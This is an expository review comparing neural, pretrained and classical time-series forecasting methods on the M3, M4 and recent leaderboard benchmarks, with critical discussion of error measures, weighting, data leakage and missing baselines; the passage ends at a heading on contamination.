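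| Method | sMAPE, months 1–6 | sMAPE, 7–12 | sMAPE, 13–18 | MASE, months 1–6 | MASE, 7–12 | MASE, 13–18 | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theta | 8.96% | 10.53% | 13.19% | 0.64 | 0.89 | 1.17 | 1.7 |
| ARIMA | 8.93% | 11.08% | 13.84% | 0.61 | 0.89 | 1.17 | 73.5 |
| ETS | 9.07% | 10.98% | 13.74% | 0.64 | 0.92 | 1.21 | 56.7 |
| Simple exponential smoothing | 9.17% | 10.85% | 13.77% | 0.67 | 0.96 | 1.29 | 1.6 |
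| Bayesian network | 9.39% | 12.08% | 14.80% | 0.64 | 0.94 | 1.20 | 141.9 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 9.53% | 12.34% | 15.00% | 0.66 | 0.98 | 1.24 | 245.6 |
| Naive2 | 10.78% | 12.46% | 15.08% | 0.76 | 1.05 | 1.35 | 1.5 |

The networks in the table forecast one month at a time and use each forecast as an input for the next. Training a separate perceptron for each of the 18 months took about 16 times as long and gave a worse average sMAPE, 12.77% against 12.29%.

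Both networks have a higher sMAPE than every classical method except Naive2 in all three parts of the horizon. According to the abstract, the same is true of MASE, but the detailed results don't support this. The Bayesian network's average MASE over the 18 months is 0.93, which is better than simple exponential smoothing (0.97) and Holt's method (0.94), which adds a trend. Its MASE is also slightly better than that of ETS in months 13 to 18. The choice of measure mattered even more for the simple recurrent network, which ranked fifth of the ten machine-learning methods by sMAPE on the one-month forecasts and second by MASE.

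The measure also affected how the researchers prepared the data. They tried ten ways of transforming, seasonally adjusting and detrending the series for the perceptron. One gave the lowest sMAPE, 7.96%, and another gave the lowest MASE, 0.55. They used the second for all the networks, which raised the perceptron's sMAPE to 8.39%. Even at 7.96%, the perceptron would have been less accurate on sMAPE than every classical method except Naive2. The researchers also chose the preparation using errors on the held-out months, which would normally make a method look better than it is, so data preparation is unlikely to explain why the networks did worse.

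Makridakis and colleagues suspected overfitting, in which a model learns the noise in its training data along with the pattern. The perceptron fitted the training data more closely than ARIMA, with a normalised squared error of 2.11% against 2.59%, but its one-month forecasts were less accurate, with an error of 8.39% against 7.19%.

The main objection to the study is that its networks had too little data. A perceptron with five inputs had 11 hidden units and therefore 78 weights, all estimated from one series of about a hundred months. Simple exponential smoothing needs only a smoothing parameter and a starting level. Cerqueira, Roque and Soares (2024), in *Forecasting with Deep Learning*, call the comparison biased towards small samples for this reason. Makridakis and colleagues acknowledge the problem and conclude that longer series might give a different result.

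The recurrent networks also had a restrictive design. To save computing time, the researchers gave every series the same network, with three inputs and six recurrent units. The simple recurrent network used linear activation functions throughout, so it could represent only linear relationships. Its poor sMAPE is therefore little evidence about recurrent networks in general.

Critics also complained that the study ignored recent advances in deep learning. The researchers later replied that no mature deep-learning package for forecasting was publicly available when they did the work in early 2017. A hybrid of exponential smoothing and a recurrent network trained across many series soon won the M4 competition, showing that the 2018 result didn't extend to networks trained in other ways. The 2018 result is still good evidence against fitting a small network to one short business series.

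### Deep ensembles trained on all the series

The same group returned to the 1,045 series with global models in *Statistical, Machine Learning and Deep Learning forecasting methods* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2022). They used four networks from GluonTS, Amazon's forecasting package: DeepAR, which is recurrent; a feed-forward network, similar to the earlier perceptron but larger; a Transformer; and WaveNet, a convolutional network first built to generate audio. They trained each one 50 times from different random starting weights and took the median forecast. The deep ensemble was the median of all 200 networks' forecasts. They mainly compared it with a classical ensemble, the median of the ETS and ARIMA forecasts.

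The deep ensemble had a sMAPE of 10.41% and a MASE of 0.86, about 5% and 2% lower than the classical ensemble's 10.97% and 0.88. None of the four network types alone beat ETS on either measure, even with 50 copies, so the deep ensemble's lead depended on combining different types.

A classical method's score can vary between implementations by more than these margins. ARIMA's sMAPE on the same series was 11.28% in the 2018 study and 11.98% in the follow-up, perhaps because of differences in preprocessing or software. That increase of 0.70 percentage points is larger than the 0.56-point gap between the two ensembles.

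The deep ensemble did slightly better still when the researchers extended the comparison to all 3,003 series in M3.

| Series | Number | Deep ensemble, sMAPE | Classical ensemble, sMAPE | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 645 | 15.29% | 16.49% | 7.3% |
| Quarterly | 756 | 8.79% | 9.50% | 7.5% |
| Monthly | 1,428 | 13.07% | 13.83% | 5.5% |
| Other | 174 | 4.32% | 4.37% | 1.1% |
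| All | 3,003 | 12.27% | 13.04% | 5.9% |

The bottom row is an average over 37,014 forecasts. A monthly series has 18 forecasts and a yearly series only six, so monthly series make up 69% of the average although they are 48% of the collection. If every series counted equally, the deep ensemble would score 11.96% and Theta 12.76%, and the ensemble's lead would grow to 6.3%. The weighting also explains why Theta scores 13.05% in this study but 12.76% in Hyndman's recalculation of the M3 results.

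In case the deep ensemble had an unfair advantage because it contains four types of model and the classical one only two, Makridakis and colleagues also tested every pair of networks. All six pairs beat the classical ensemble, by between 0.4% and 6.1%. The pair of DeepAR and the feed-forward network scored 12.25%, marginally better than all four types together. The deep ensemble also beat the classical one when they added a second forecast origin, scoring 12.60% over the two origins against 13.50%.

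Training on many series did not by itself make a model accurate. A linear regression trained across the series scored 16.99%, worse than Naive2's 15.46%. It did reasonably well on yearly data but badly on quarterly and monthly data, where it had to fit series with different seasonal patterns using one set of linear weights.

The deep ensemble also had the best mean rank, and its lead over every other method in the test was statistically significant. DeepAR had a lower mean sMAPE than the classical ensemble (12.71% against 13.04%) but a worse mean rank.

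#### Short and long horizons

On the 1,045 monthly series, the deep ensemble's sMAPE was 8.1% higher than the classical ensemble's for the first month, became lower in the fourth, and was 8.4% lower for the eighteenth. Over the first six months together, the deep ensemble had the better sMAPE (8.83% against 8.93%), but the classical ensemble had the better MASE (0.61 against 0.62).

Makridakis and colleagues attribute the deep ensemble's advantage at long horizons to training: the deep networks are trained to forecast the whole horizon, whereas ETS and ARIMA are fitted to minimise errors one step ahead. They tested this by fitting Holt's method to the same series in two ways. Minimising one-step errors gave better forecasts at short horizons, while minimising errors over all 18 steps gave better ones at long horizons. Some of the deep ensemble's advantage at long horizons may therefore come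 from its training target, which a classical method could also use.

#### Computing cost

For the 1,045 series, training the deep ensemble and producing its forecasts took 20,680 minutes, or just over 14 days. The classical ensemble took 78 minutes. Choosing the networks' settings took another 7,289 hours, or about 304 days. The researchers found that about 75 networks would have been nearly as accurate as 200, with roughly a third of the computation. Pretrained forecasters have since spared users most of this computation.

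### Recurrent networks on six data sets

M3 is only one source of data, and the deep ensemble took too much computation for everyday use. In *Recurrent Neural Networks for Time Series Forecasting*, Hewamalage, Bergmeir and Bandara (2019) asked whether standard recurrent networks could replace ETS and ARIMA for people who are not experts in neural networks. They built 36 models from four architectures, three types of recurrent unit and three training algorithms. They trained each as a global model and took the median forecast of ten training runs.

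The table gives mean sMAPE on the six competition data sets. The researchers used Suilin's modified version of sMAPE for Wikipedia, NN5 and Tourism, which contain zeros.

| Data set | ETS | ARIMA | Best recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIF 2016, monthly banking and artificial series | 11.88% | 11.70% | 10.23% |
| Wikipedia, daily page views | 53.50% | 47.96% | 45.62% |
| M3, monthly | 14.14% | 14.25% | 14.11% |
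| NN5, daily cash withdrawals | 21.57% | 25.91% | 21.53% |
| Tourism, monthly | 19.02% | 19.74% | 19.44% |
| M4, monthly | 13.53% | 13.08% | 13.38% |

A recurrent network has the lowest error on four of the six data sets, but the last column is biased in the networks' favor because it reports whichever configuration scored best on the test data. There were 72 configurations on M3 and 90 on NN5, counting versions with and without seasonal adjustment and, for the daily data, with longer inputs. Only one of the 72 beat ETS on M3, and only two of the 90 did on NN5. With so many attempts, leads of 0.03 and 0.04 percentage points could easily be due to chance.

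Hewamalage and colleagues compared each network with ETS and ARIMA using signed-rank tests, corrected for the number of comparisons. Some networks were significantly better than both classical methods on the Wikipedia data. On NN5, some were significantly better than ARIMA but none was better than ETS. No network was significantly better than either method on the other four data sets, including CIF 2016, where the best network's mean sMAPE was 13% below ARIMA's. The signed-rank test limits the influence of large differences, so much of that lead may come from a minority of the 72 series.

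The researchers also calculated the median and the mean rank for sMAPE and all three summaries for MASE. They describe two comparisons, one on the Tourism data set and one across all six data sets, in which the winner depends on the summary used.

| Comparison | Winner by mean sMAPE | Winner by other summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Networks, ETS and ARIMA on Tourism | ETS | A recurrent network, by median sMAPE |
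| The four architectures on all six data sets | Sequence-to-sequence with a dense output layer | Stacked, by median and rank for sMAPE and by mean, median and rank for MASE |

A stacked network passes the data through one or more recurrent layers to produce the forecast. A sequence-to-sequence network condenses the history, then uses a separate component to forecast from it. Hewamalage and colleagues attribute both reversals to series with unusually large errors. They suggest that a global model's weights, which must suit the whole data set, can fit a few unusual series badly.

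On most of the data sets, the networks also did better when the data were seasonally adjusted first. On M3, the best score was 14.11% with adjustment and 15.26% without it. On Tourism, four configurations without adjustment scored 199.97%, almost the worst score possible. Adjustment made little difference on NN5, where all the series cover the same dates and have similar seasonal patterns, so a global model can learn one pattern for all of them. It was also unnecessary for the Wikipedia data, which have little seasonality.

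The researchers trained linear regressions both on single series and on all the series together, to separate the benefit of pooling data from that of using a network. Pooling improved the regressions on Wikipedia, M3 and NN5 if they used enough past values, but made them worse on CIF 2016, Tourism and M4. The recurrent networks mostly beat both kinds of regression on these last three data sets, so their greater flexibility seems to have helped even where pooling alone did not.

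This flexibility again took a lot of time. On NN5, the best network took 14.3 hours, about three-quarters of it spent choosing settings, while ARIMA took 18 minutes and ETS took 53 seconds. The network improved on ETS by 0.04 percentage points.

### NHITS under different conditions

By 2024, newer designs had outperformed standard recurrent networks on many benchmarks. Cerqueira and colleagues tested one of them, NHITS, which uses stacked blocks of feed-forward layers to process a series at several time resolutions and uses interpolation to produce long forecasts. They trained a separate global model for each data set and frequency, using default settings. They compared NHITS with ARIMA, ETS, Theta, simple exponential smoothing, the seasonal naive forecast and a random walk with drift, which extends the last value along the series' average past trend.

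The test covered 99,140 yearly, quarterly and monthly series from M3, M4 and Tourism, and used sMAPE as its only error measure. M4 supplied 96% of the series, so the overall averages mostly reflect results on M4.

NHITS had the lowest mean sMAPE overall and at each of the three frequencies, though it was less competitive on yearly data. It also had the lowest average error when each method was measured on its own worst 5% of series. But it beat Theta on only about half of the series, so its lower mean must come from winning by larger margins than it lost by.

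Unlike the deep ensemble, NHITS led without combining different types of network, but it was compared only with single methods. In Makridakis and colleagues' follow-up, the combination of ETS and ARIMA was more accurate than either alone, so a classical combination would have been a harder test for NHITS.

NHITS's lead also depended on the forecast horizon. It was about as accurate as Theta and ETS at the first step and clearly better at the last. The deep ensemble showed a similar pattern on M3.

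Cerqueira and colleagues then looked at difficult series, which they defined as the 5% on which the seasonal naive forecast had the highest sMAPE. NHITS still came first, but by a smaller margin. sMAPE tends to be high when values are close to zero, so some of these series may count as difficult because of their small values rather than a complicated pattern.

NHITS lost its lead on anomalies, which Cerqueira and colleagues defined as observations outside the seasonal naive forecast's 99% prediction interval. ETS had the lowest mean sMAPE on these observations, while simple exponential smoothing and Theta did better than NHITS on the worst 5% of cases. They conclude that NHITS may handle unexpected values less well than classical methods.

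The result is weak evidence for choosing a classical method, because the test selects observations after their values are known. A method that always forecasts 20% too high would look good on months selected for unexpectedly high sales, but nobody can identify those months in advance. The definition may also favour ETS, because the seasonal naive forecast ignores trends. A series that keeps growing can move outside that forecast's prediction interval, and a method that follows the trend will then do well on an observation that was not really a surprise.

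## The M4 competition scored by means and by medians

M4, which supplied most of the series in the NHITS test, was a forecasting competition that ran from 1 January to 31 May 2018. *The M4 Competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) compares 61 methods on the competition's 100,000 series. According to SAS's *M4 forecasting competition results and commentary* (2020), 49 of these were competitors' entries; the other 12 were reference methods such as Naive2, ETS and ARIMA. A partly neural method won on the official score, which averages each method's errors. If medians replace the means, it falls to second place by about 0.1%.

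### The data and the official score

The organisers drew the series at random from a database of 900,000, most of them about business and the economy. *Echo State Networks for Time Series Forecasting* (Häußer, 2026) reports that they left out intermittent series and removed anything that would identify a series. They also added a constant where necessary to keep values from falling below 10. This avoided sMAPE's problems with zeros but made the adjusted series' sMAPE depend partly on an arbitrary constant.

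The organisers ranked the point forecasts by OWA, which takes four steps to compute:

1. Average a method's errors over the horizon of each series, which gives one sMAPE and one MASE per series.
2. Take the mean of each measure over all the series.
3. Divide each mean by Naive2's mean.
4. Average the two ratios.

As a formula,

OWA = ½ × (sMAPE / sMAPE of Naive2 + MASE / MASE of Naive2)

Naive2 has an OWA of 1, and lower is better. Löning and Király (2020), in *Forecasting with sktime*, rebuilt several M4 methods in Python, including Theta-bc, an improved Theta method that Legaki and Koutsouri had entered. The rebuilt Theta-bc has a mean sMAPE of 11.952% and a mean MASE of 1.583, compared with 13.564% and 1.912 for Naive2. The ratios are 0.881 and 0.828, which average to an OWA of 0.855.

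Egrioglu and Fildes (2020) recount in *A Note on the Robustness of Performance of Methods and Rankings* that the organisers put the correlation between sMAPE and MASE at about 0.90. The two measures can still rank methods differently, so the organisers combined them into a single ranking. They divided by Naive2's score only once, at the end, which they considered more robust than averaging a separate ratio for each series. This prevents a near-zero Naive2 error on a single series from distorting the result.

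This order of steps also gives more weight to series with large errors. The winner's median MASE is 2.14 on yearly series and 0.69 on monthly ones, so a typical yearly series has about three times the influence of a monthly one on the MASE half of OWA. Löning and Király list an overall OWA of 0.876 for Theta-bc instead of 0.855. Calculating OWA separately for each frequency and averaging the six results, weighted by the number of series, gives the same figure as theirs. Theta-bc does best on yearly data, so its score is worse when those series lose their extra weight. The 0.021 difference is larger than the gap between the winner (0.833) and the runner-up (0.847) in the same table.

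### The official result

Slawek Smyl's hybrid of exponential smoothing and a recurrent network came first, and FFORMA, Montero-Manso and colleagues' method for combining forecasts, came second. Six of the other eight entries in the top ten combined classical methods, one combined classical methods with machine learning, and one, Theta-bc, was a single classical method. None of the six pure machine-learning entries beat Comb, the average of three forms of exponential smoothing, and only one beat Naive2, according to the University of Nicosia's *The M Competitions and Their Far Reaching Contributions*.

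The table gives Löning and Király's OWA figures for each frequency.

| Frequency | Series | Horizon | Smyl | FFORMA | Theta-bc | Comb | Best pure machine-learning entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 23,000 | 6 | 0.778 | 0.799 | 0.776 | 0.886 | 0.859 |
| Quarterly | 24,000 | 8 | 0.847 | 0.847 | 0.893 | 0.885 | 0.939 |
| Monthly | 48,000 | 18 | 0.836 | 0.858 | 0.904 | 0.930 | 0.941 |
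| Weekly | 359 | 13 | 0.851 | 0.796 | 0.964 | 0.911 | 0.996 |
| Daily | 4,227 | 14 | 1.046 | 1.019 | 0.996 | 0.982 | 1.071 |
| Hourly | 414 | 48 | 0.440 | 0.484 | 1.009 | 1.506 | 0.634 |

Pure machine learning did much better than Theta-bc and Comb on hourly data. The best such entry, a convolutional network, scored 0.634. Löning and Király later fitted a random forest to one series at a time, and it scored 0.493. But only 414 of the series are hourly, so the hourly results hardly affected the overall ranking.

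The organisers' reference networks were also less accurate than they could have been. When Löning and Király refitted them with different software, the multilayer perceptron's sMAPE fell by 5% to 62%, depending on the frequency of the series, and the recurrent network's by 9% to 33%. Both still had an OWA above 1.

#### How the two leading methods work

Smyl's method uses exponential smoothing for what is particular to each series and a neural network for what many series have in common. On a monthly series, the smoothing part tracks a level, l, and a seasonal factor, s:

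lₜ = α × yₜ / sₜ + (1 − α) × lₜ₋₁

sₜ₊₁₂ = β × yₜ / lₜ + (1 − β) × sₜ

Here α and β are numbers between 0 and 1 that set how quickly the level and the seasonal factors adapt. The method divides a window of recent values by the latest level and the seasonal factors, takes logarithms and passes the results to an LSTM. Undoing the logarithms and the division turns the network's output into the forecast for the next 18 months. Training adjusts each series' own α and β together with the network's weights, which many series share. The final forecast averages the forecasts from many versions of the model.

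Smyl (2020), in *A hybrid method of exponential smoothing and recurrent neural networks*, explains how the competition's score influenced the choice of training loss. sMAPE and MASE both divide absolute error by a measure of size, and the network's data are already divided by the level, so plain absolute error seemed a reasonable substitute for both. In tests on past data the forecasts were too high, probably because of the logarithms. Smyl therefore switched to a loss that penalises high forecasts up to 1.22 times as much as low ones.

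FFORMA forecasts each series with nine methods and takes a weighted average of the results. It chooses the weights from features of the series, such as the strength of its seasonality, using gradient-boosted decision trees, a machine-learning technique that combines many small trees. Cawood and van Zyl (2022), in *Evaluating State of the Art, Forecasting Ensembles- and Meta-learning Strategies*, give the training target as the sum of each method's weight times its contribution to OWA, the competition's official score.

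#### N-BEATS

In 2019 N-BEATS, a purely neural method by Oreshkin and colleagues, outperformed Smyl's hybrid. It is a stack of blocks made of fully connected layers. Each block produces a partial forecast and a reconstruction of the part of its input it has modeled. The next block receives the previous block's input minus that reconstruction, and the final forecast is the sum of the partial forecasts.

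Cawood and van Zyl reproduce the OWA of N-BEATS on the three largest groups of series: 0.758 on yearly, 0.800 on quarterly and 0.819 on monthly data. The weighted average is 0.799, about 3% below Smyl's 0.825. N-BEATS shows that the poor results of the pure machine-learning entries in 2018 did not reflect a general limit of neural networks. However, the test conditions were not quite the same as for the competitors, because the organisers had already released the test values.

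Cawood and van Zyl report an even lower average, 0.788, for a version of FFORMA that includes Smyl's forecasts among those it combines. This figure is not comparable with the competition scores because they used errors from the test period to choose the weights. They split the series into ten groups and chose each group's weights using the errors on the other nine. If a downturn during the test period hurt methods that extend trends, the weights could reflect it, whereas competitors had to forecast without that information.

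### Egrioglu and Fildes's re-scoring

Egrioglu and Fildes rescored the ten best entries and Naive2 using the median over the series instead of the mean. They also counted how often each entry had the lowest sMAPE of the ten.

| Official rank | Entry | Median sMAPE | Median MASE | OWA from medians | Series won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Smyl | 6.265% | 0.933 | 0.8048 | 18.5% |
| 2 | FFORMA | 6.259% | 0.932 | 0.8037 | 11.0% |
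| 3 | Pawlikowski and colleagues | 6.361% | 0.927 | 0.8082 | 8.7% |
| 4 | Jaganathan and Prakash | 6.356% | 0.940 | 0.8136 | 7.4% |
| 5 | Fiorucci and Louzada | 6.303% | 0.948 | 0.8135 | 6.8% |
| 6 | Petropoulos and Svetunkov | 6.355% | 0.949 | 0.8174 | 6.9% |
| 7 | Shaub | 6.490% | 0.979 | 0.8392 | 7.4% |
| 8 | Legaki and Koutsouri (Theta-bc) | 6.547% | 1.005 | 0.8540 | 8.6% |
| 9 | Doornik, Hendry and Castle | 6.670% | 0.975 | 0.8487 | 10.4% |
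| 10 | Pedregal and colleagues | 6.536% | 0.983 | 0.8438 | 14.2% |

FFORMA leads on median sMAPE and on OWA computed from medians, and Pawlikowski and colleagues lead on median MASE. Egrioglu and Fildes conclude that the rankings "dramatically changed", but the OWA column hardly supports this. Three pairs of entries swap places (FFORMA and Smyl, fourth and fifth, eighth and tenth), and the other four stay where they were. FFORMA's lead over Smyl is 0.1% on both OWA and sMAPE. More surprisingly, plain ETS, one of the reference methods, has an OWA of 0.847, which beats the entries that officially came eighth and ninth.

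The order changes more on sMAPE alone, where the rank correlation between the two orders is 0.77. Egrioglu and Fildes also report that the correlations on monthly, weekly and hourly data are not significant, and infer that those rankings are completely different. With ten methods, a rank correlation above about 0.65 is significant at the 5% level, so the monthly figure of 0.745 shows clear agreement. The weekly and hourly correlations, 0.442 and 0.527, are weak, but those two groups together contain fewer than 800 series.

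At least one of their rankings by mean is also wrong. They place Jaganathan and Prakash ahead of FFORMA on both sMAPE and MASE, but FFORMA has the better official OWA. The OWA formula makes that combination impossible.

Smyl's entry wins the most series, with almost twice the 10% average. The tenth-placed entry comes second with 14.2%, but this doesn't necessarily mean that it deserved a higher rank. Most of the top ten entries average the forecasts of similar classical methods, so their own forecasts are probably close together and they split the wins. A more unusual method can win often by being right when the others are all slightly wrong, and still have large errors on other series.

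### Is the mean unsuitable?

Egrioglu and Fildes argue that the mean is the wrong summary because the errors are strongly skewed. Cawood and van Zyl accept this and describe the official ranking as flawed. But skewness alone doesn't make the mean the wrong target for someone whose costs add up across series. The mean's drawback is that a few extreme errors can move it.

Häußer's study contains an example of this problem. It tests echo state networks, a type of recurrent network with mostly fixed random weights, on 2,400 monthly M4 series, using 30 different sets of random weights. The network with the worst mean MASE, 0.907, has a typical median of 0.717. Its mean is high because of a single series with a MASE of 60.4. If that score had been 8, about the worst that the other networks produced, the mean would have been 0.885, level with the third-best network.

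In M4 itself, one such error would raise the mean MASE by only about 0.0006, because there are 100,000 series. It would take many such errors to determine whether Smyl or FFORMA scored better. Goulet Coulombe (2026), in *Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting*, also found little sign that methods with good average accuracy often fail badly. The study treats a method's improvement over a benchmark on each series like the return on an investment, and divides the average improvement by a measure of its variability or losses. On the 48,000 monthly series, methods that rank highly on MASE also rank highly on these risk-adjusted measures.

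A single median over all six frequencies can miss large improvements on yearly series. Smyl's overall median MASE is 0.933, but the median on yearly series alone is 2.14, so most yearly series lie above the overall median. Lowering the MASE on one of them from 3 to 2 would leave the overall median unchanged. Smyl's OWA on yearly data is 0.021 lower than FFORMA's, and the overall median largely doesn't reflect that advantage. It also isn't really a typical score, since scores on yearly and monthly series differ so much.

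Taking the median within each frequency avoids this problem. When OWA is computed from these medians, Theta-bc is best on yearly data, FFORMA on quarterly and monthly, the entry by Pawlikowski and colleagues on weekly and daily, and the entry by Doornik and colleagues on hourly. Smyl's entry is not best at any of the six frequencies, though it is within 1% of the best on the three largest groups. These results support Egrioglu and Fildes's other conclusion, that no method is best for every kind of series, much better than the change in the overall order does.

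The choice between mean and median matters more for some classical methods than for the M4 leaders. On hourly data, Cawood and van Zyl report a lower median OWA for ARIMA than for Smyl's hybrid (0.332 against 0.370) but a much higher mean (0.577 against 0.440). ARIMA is therefore very accurate on many hourly series but very inaccurate on others. In Häußer's benchmark of another 2,400 monthly series, ARIMA has the best mean MASE of the four main classical methods but the worst median. Smyl's hybrid beats all four on both the mean and the median of both measures, so its advantage over single classical methods doesn't depend on this choice.

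A ranking of the top M4 entries on a subset of the series can also differ from the official one, even when both use means. On the 1,000 monthly series that Ebrahim and colleagues used to compare pretrained forecasters with older methods, FFORMA leads Smyl, with an OWA of 0.831 against 0.848. On all 48,000 monthly series, Smyl leads with 0.836 against 0.858. The smaller sample contains no series from the shortest third, so chance may not be the only reason for the difference.

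### The unusual scores on daily series

Pawlikowski and colleagues lead on median MASE because of their daily forecasts. On yearly, quarterly and monthly data, which make up 95% of the series, their median MASE is higher than both Smyl's and FFORMA's. On daily data it is 1.65, while the other nine entries score between 2.31 and 2.51. Their OWA computed from daily medians is 0.710. The other entries range from 0.984 to 1.078, about the same as Naive2.

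The entry also correctly predicted whether a value would rise or fall in 59.4% of daily forecasts, compared with about 47% for each of the others. Many daily series, such as asset prices, behave almost like random walks, so an advantage this large suggests that the entry used information the others didn't have.

In *Correlated daily time series and forecasting in the M4 competition*, Ingel, Shahroudi and colleagues (2020) combined five statistical methods with a "correlator", which uses series that move together. When they checked their forecasts against the released test values, the correlator accounted for most of their improvement over the naive forecast. They attribute part of its success to data leakage, meaning that the training data contained information about the test values.

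The leakage arose partly because the test periods of different series covered different dates. If the training data for one share index end in March and those for a closely related index end in June, the second series shows roughly what the first did in April. M4 supplied no dates, but a program can align two series by sliding one along the other until their movements match. Ingel and colleagues also blame quality problems in the original data.

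Pawlikowski's team probably benefited from the same leakage, since their scores fit the pattern, but the scores alone can't prove it. If the team did benefit, their first place on median MASE is weak evidence of how well the method would forecast when no other series reveals the future values.

Egrioglu and Fildes report that Pawlikowski's entry had the lowest sMAPE on only 7.1% of the daily series. This is hard to reconcile with its median sMAPE on the daily series, which is 27% below the next best. Other entries may each have been slightly more accurate on some of the series, but an error in the counts seems at least as likely.

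### How papers of 2026 use M4

M4 is still a standard test for new neural forecasters. Researchers typically test long-horizon forecasts on data with several related variables, such as electricity or weather measurements, and score the forecasts by mean squared and mean absolute error. For short horizons, they use M4 and report sMAPE, MASE and OWA. *CLAIR* (2026), *IMRouter* (2026), *Beyond Similarity* (2026) and *Causal Semantic Alignment for LLM-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) all test forecasters built on large language models this way.

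Some of these papers treat M4 quite differently from the original competition. *Causal Semantic Alignment for LLM-based Time Series Forecasting* describes the M4 data as "marketing time series" and gives the models an input only twice as long as the horizon, so a yearly forecast uses just 12 past values even if the series has hundreds. *Generalizing Multi-Scale Time-Series Modeling with a Single Operator* (2026) lists the yearly series as demographic, although only 1,088 of the 23,000 are. The paper also trains its network on sMAPE, which makes up half of OWA.

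That paper and *CLAIR* both list training and test sets for M4 but no validation set. Researchers can still choose a model's settings fairly by holding back the end of each training series. Otherwise, they would have to use the test values, which competitors in 2018 did not have.

OWA isn't always calculated the same way. *Beyond Similarity* reports that its model has the best average sMAPE and MASE, but that another model has the best OWA. If every OWA were calculated from those two averages and the same Naive2 scores, the model with the best sMAPE and MASE would also have the best OWA. The researchers may have averaged separate OWAs for the six frequencies, or copied results that others had calculated differently.

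#### Missing baselines

A more serious problem is which methods the comparisons leave out. *Beyond Holistic Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) splits neural forecasters into interchangeable parts and introduces TSCOMP, a system that predicts which combination of parts will suit a new data set. The paper's main M4 comparison includes TSCOMP and seven other neural models, but not Theta, FFORMA or Smyl's hybrid.

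The table lists four of the neural models and Löning and Király's version of Theta-bc. The last column shows the official formula applied to the averages, using the same Naive2 scores for every method.

| Method | sMAPE | MASE | OWA as reported | OWA from the averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSCOMP | 12.004% | 1.574 | 0.869 | 0.854 |
| Theta-bc | 11.952% | 1.583 | 0.876 | 0.855 |
| TimeMixer | 11.880% | 1.604 | 0.875 | 0.857 |
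| TimeXer | 12.289% | 1.677 | 0.919 | 0.892 |
| iTransformer | 12.793% | 1.757 | 0.959 | 0.931 |

If Liang and colleagues' averages give every series equal weight, as M4's do, Theta-bc is level with the best of their neural models and clearly ahead of TimeXer and iTransformer. Theta-bc learns from one series at a time, and forecasting all 100,000 took the equivalent of about eight minutes on the M4 organisers' computer. Smyl's hybrid and FFORMA, at 0.833 and 0.847 in Löning and Király's table, score better than TSCOMP's reported 0.869. TSCOMP may still be useful for designing neural networks, but it ranks first on M4 only because the comparison leaves out methods from 2018.

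An OWA below 1 means that a model beats Naive2 on average, as *IMRouter* notes. This is a low bar for a new model, since Comb already scores 0.914.

Häußer's comparison has the opposite gap. It includes ETS, ARIMA, Theta and Smyl's hybrid, but no neural design newer than M4. It compares the echo state network with only two other purely neural methods, the M4 organisers' reference networks, using the forecasts the organisers published for the competition. On monthly data, these networks have an OWA of about 1.6, compared with 0.918 for the echo state network. Löning and Király had already shown that refitting the same kinds of network lowers their sMAPE on M4's monthly series by 28% to 31%, so much of the echo state network's lead over them may come from the poor quality of the 2018 versions.

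## Pretrained forecasters against classical methods

Pretrained forecasters are now far ahead of classical methods on the public leaderboards. Their lead is smaller on data they cannot have trained on, and it disappears on some kinds of series.

### Leaderboard scores in late 2026

*Timestral* (Petralia, Gavaudan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a family of pretrained forecasters from the French company Mistral and compares it with competitors as of 15 October 2026. The table shows seven of the models that have scores on all three leaderboards. Each figure is a skill score based on MASE, so higher is better.

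| Model | Developer | GIFT-Eval | TIME | fev-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timestral-209M | Mistral | 34.3% | 37.4% | 39.5% |
| t0-gamma | The Forecasting Company | 33.9% | 36.3% | 38.0% |
| TimesFM 3.0 | Google | 33.3% | 36.0% | 37.8% |
| Toto 2.0, largest version | Datadog | 30.4% | 35.8% | 32.5% |
| Chronos-2 | Amazon | 30.2% | 33.8% | 35.5% |
| TimesFM 2.5 | Google | 29.5% | 33.1% | 30.2% |
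| Moirai 2.0 | Salesforce | 27.2% | 29.7% | 27.2% |

The order changes quickly. In September, *t0* still listed TimesFM 3.0 as the leader on GIFT-Eval among released models that need no fitting.

The only classical method in this comparison is the seasonal naive forecast, which is weak. fev-bench is a harder test because it includes the combination of classical methods, which has a skill score of 16.4%. Timestral-209M's average error is therefore about 28% below the combination's, and Chronos-2's is about 23% below. Ansari and colleagues also report that Chronos-2's win rate by MASE is 41.6 percentage points above the combination's.

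Part of this lead comes from extra information. In 68 of the 100 tasks, a model can use related series or outside variables such as planned promotions, which the classical methods in the combination ignore. When Ansari and colleagues made Chronos-2 forecast each series from that series' history alone, its skill score fell by 4.1 points to about 31%, still almost twice the combination's score.

Ansari and colleagues forecast 110 components of the German consumer price index from 2021 to 2025. When Chronos-2 forecast each component alone, it was about as accurate as AutoARIMA, AutoETS and an optimised version of Theta. It was significantly better than AutoARIMA and AutoETS only when it forecast related components, such as different kinds of food, together.

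#### Places on the public boards

Timestral-209M ranks first in every column of its developers' table, but in November 2026 Timestral ranked 11th on the GIFT-Eval leaderboard, third on TIME and fourth on fev-bench (Sikder and Pillutla, 2026, *What a Forecasting Leaderboard Can Establish*). One reason for its lower rank on GIFT-Eval is that the leaderboard also accepts agentic pipelines, which choose or combine several forecasters for each series. On 7 September these pipelines held the top ten places, and nine of the ten declared no code for reproducing their results.

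GIFT-Eval has too few separate data sets to support such a fine ordering. Sikder and Pillutla count 28 behind its 97 tasks, rather than 55, because they treat the same data at different frequencies as one data set. With so few, two neighbours in the top ten typically need to differ by 6.8 places in mean rank for a test to detect the difference reliably, but the median gap between neighbours is 0.91.

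It is also unclear whether a pipeline is better than a single pretrained model. By mean rank, only two other entries are statistically indistinguishable from the leader, and both are pipelines. By the geometric mean of relative MASE, the leading group has 16 entries, including TimesFM 3.0, a single pretrained model.

Changing how much history a model receives can affect its error by more than the gap between first and tenth place on a leaderboard. Sikder and Pillutla ran four pretrained models on 70 GIFT-Eval tasks, first with the history length that the benchmark's example code uses for each model and then with only the last 512 observations. The shorter history raised the error of Moirai 2.0 by 6.2% and that of TimesFM 2.5 and Toto 1.0 by 15.3%, compared with a spread of 11.8% across the top ten. Leaderboards do not list the history length, so two people can run the same model with different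 settings and get quite different scores.

### Contamination

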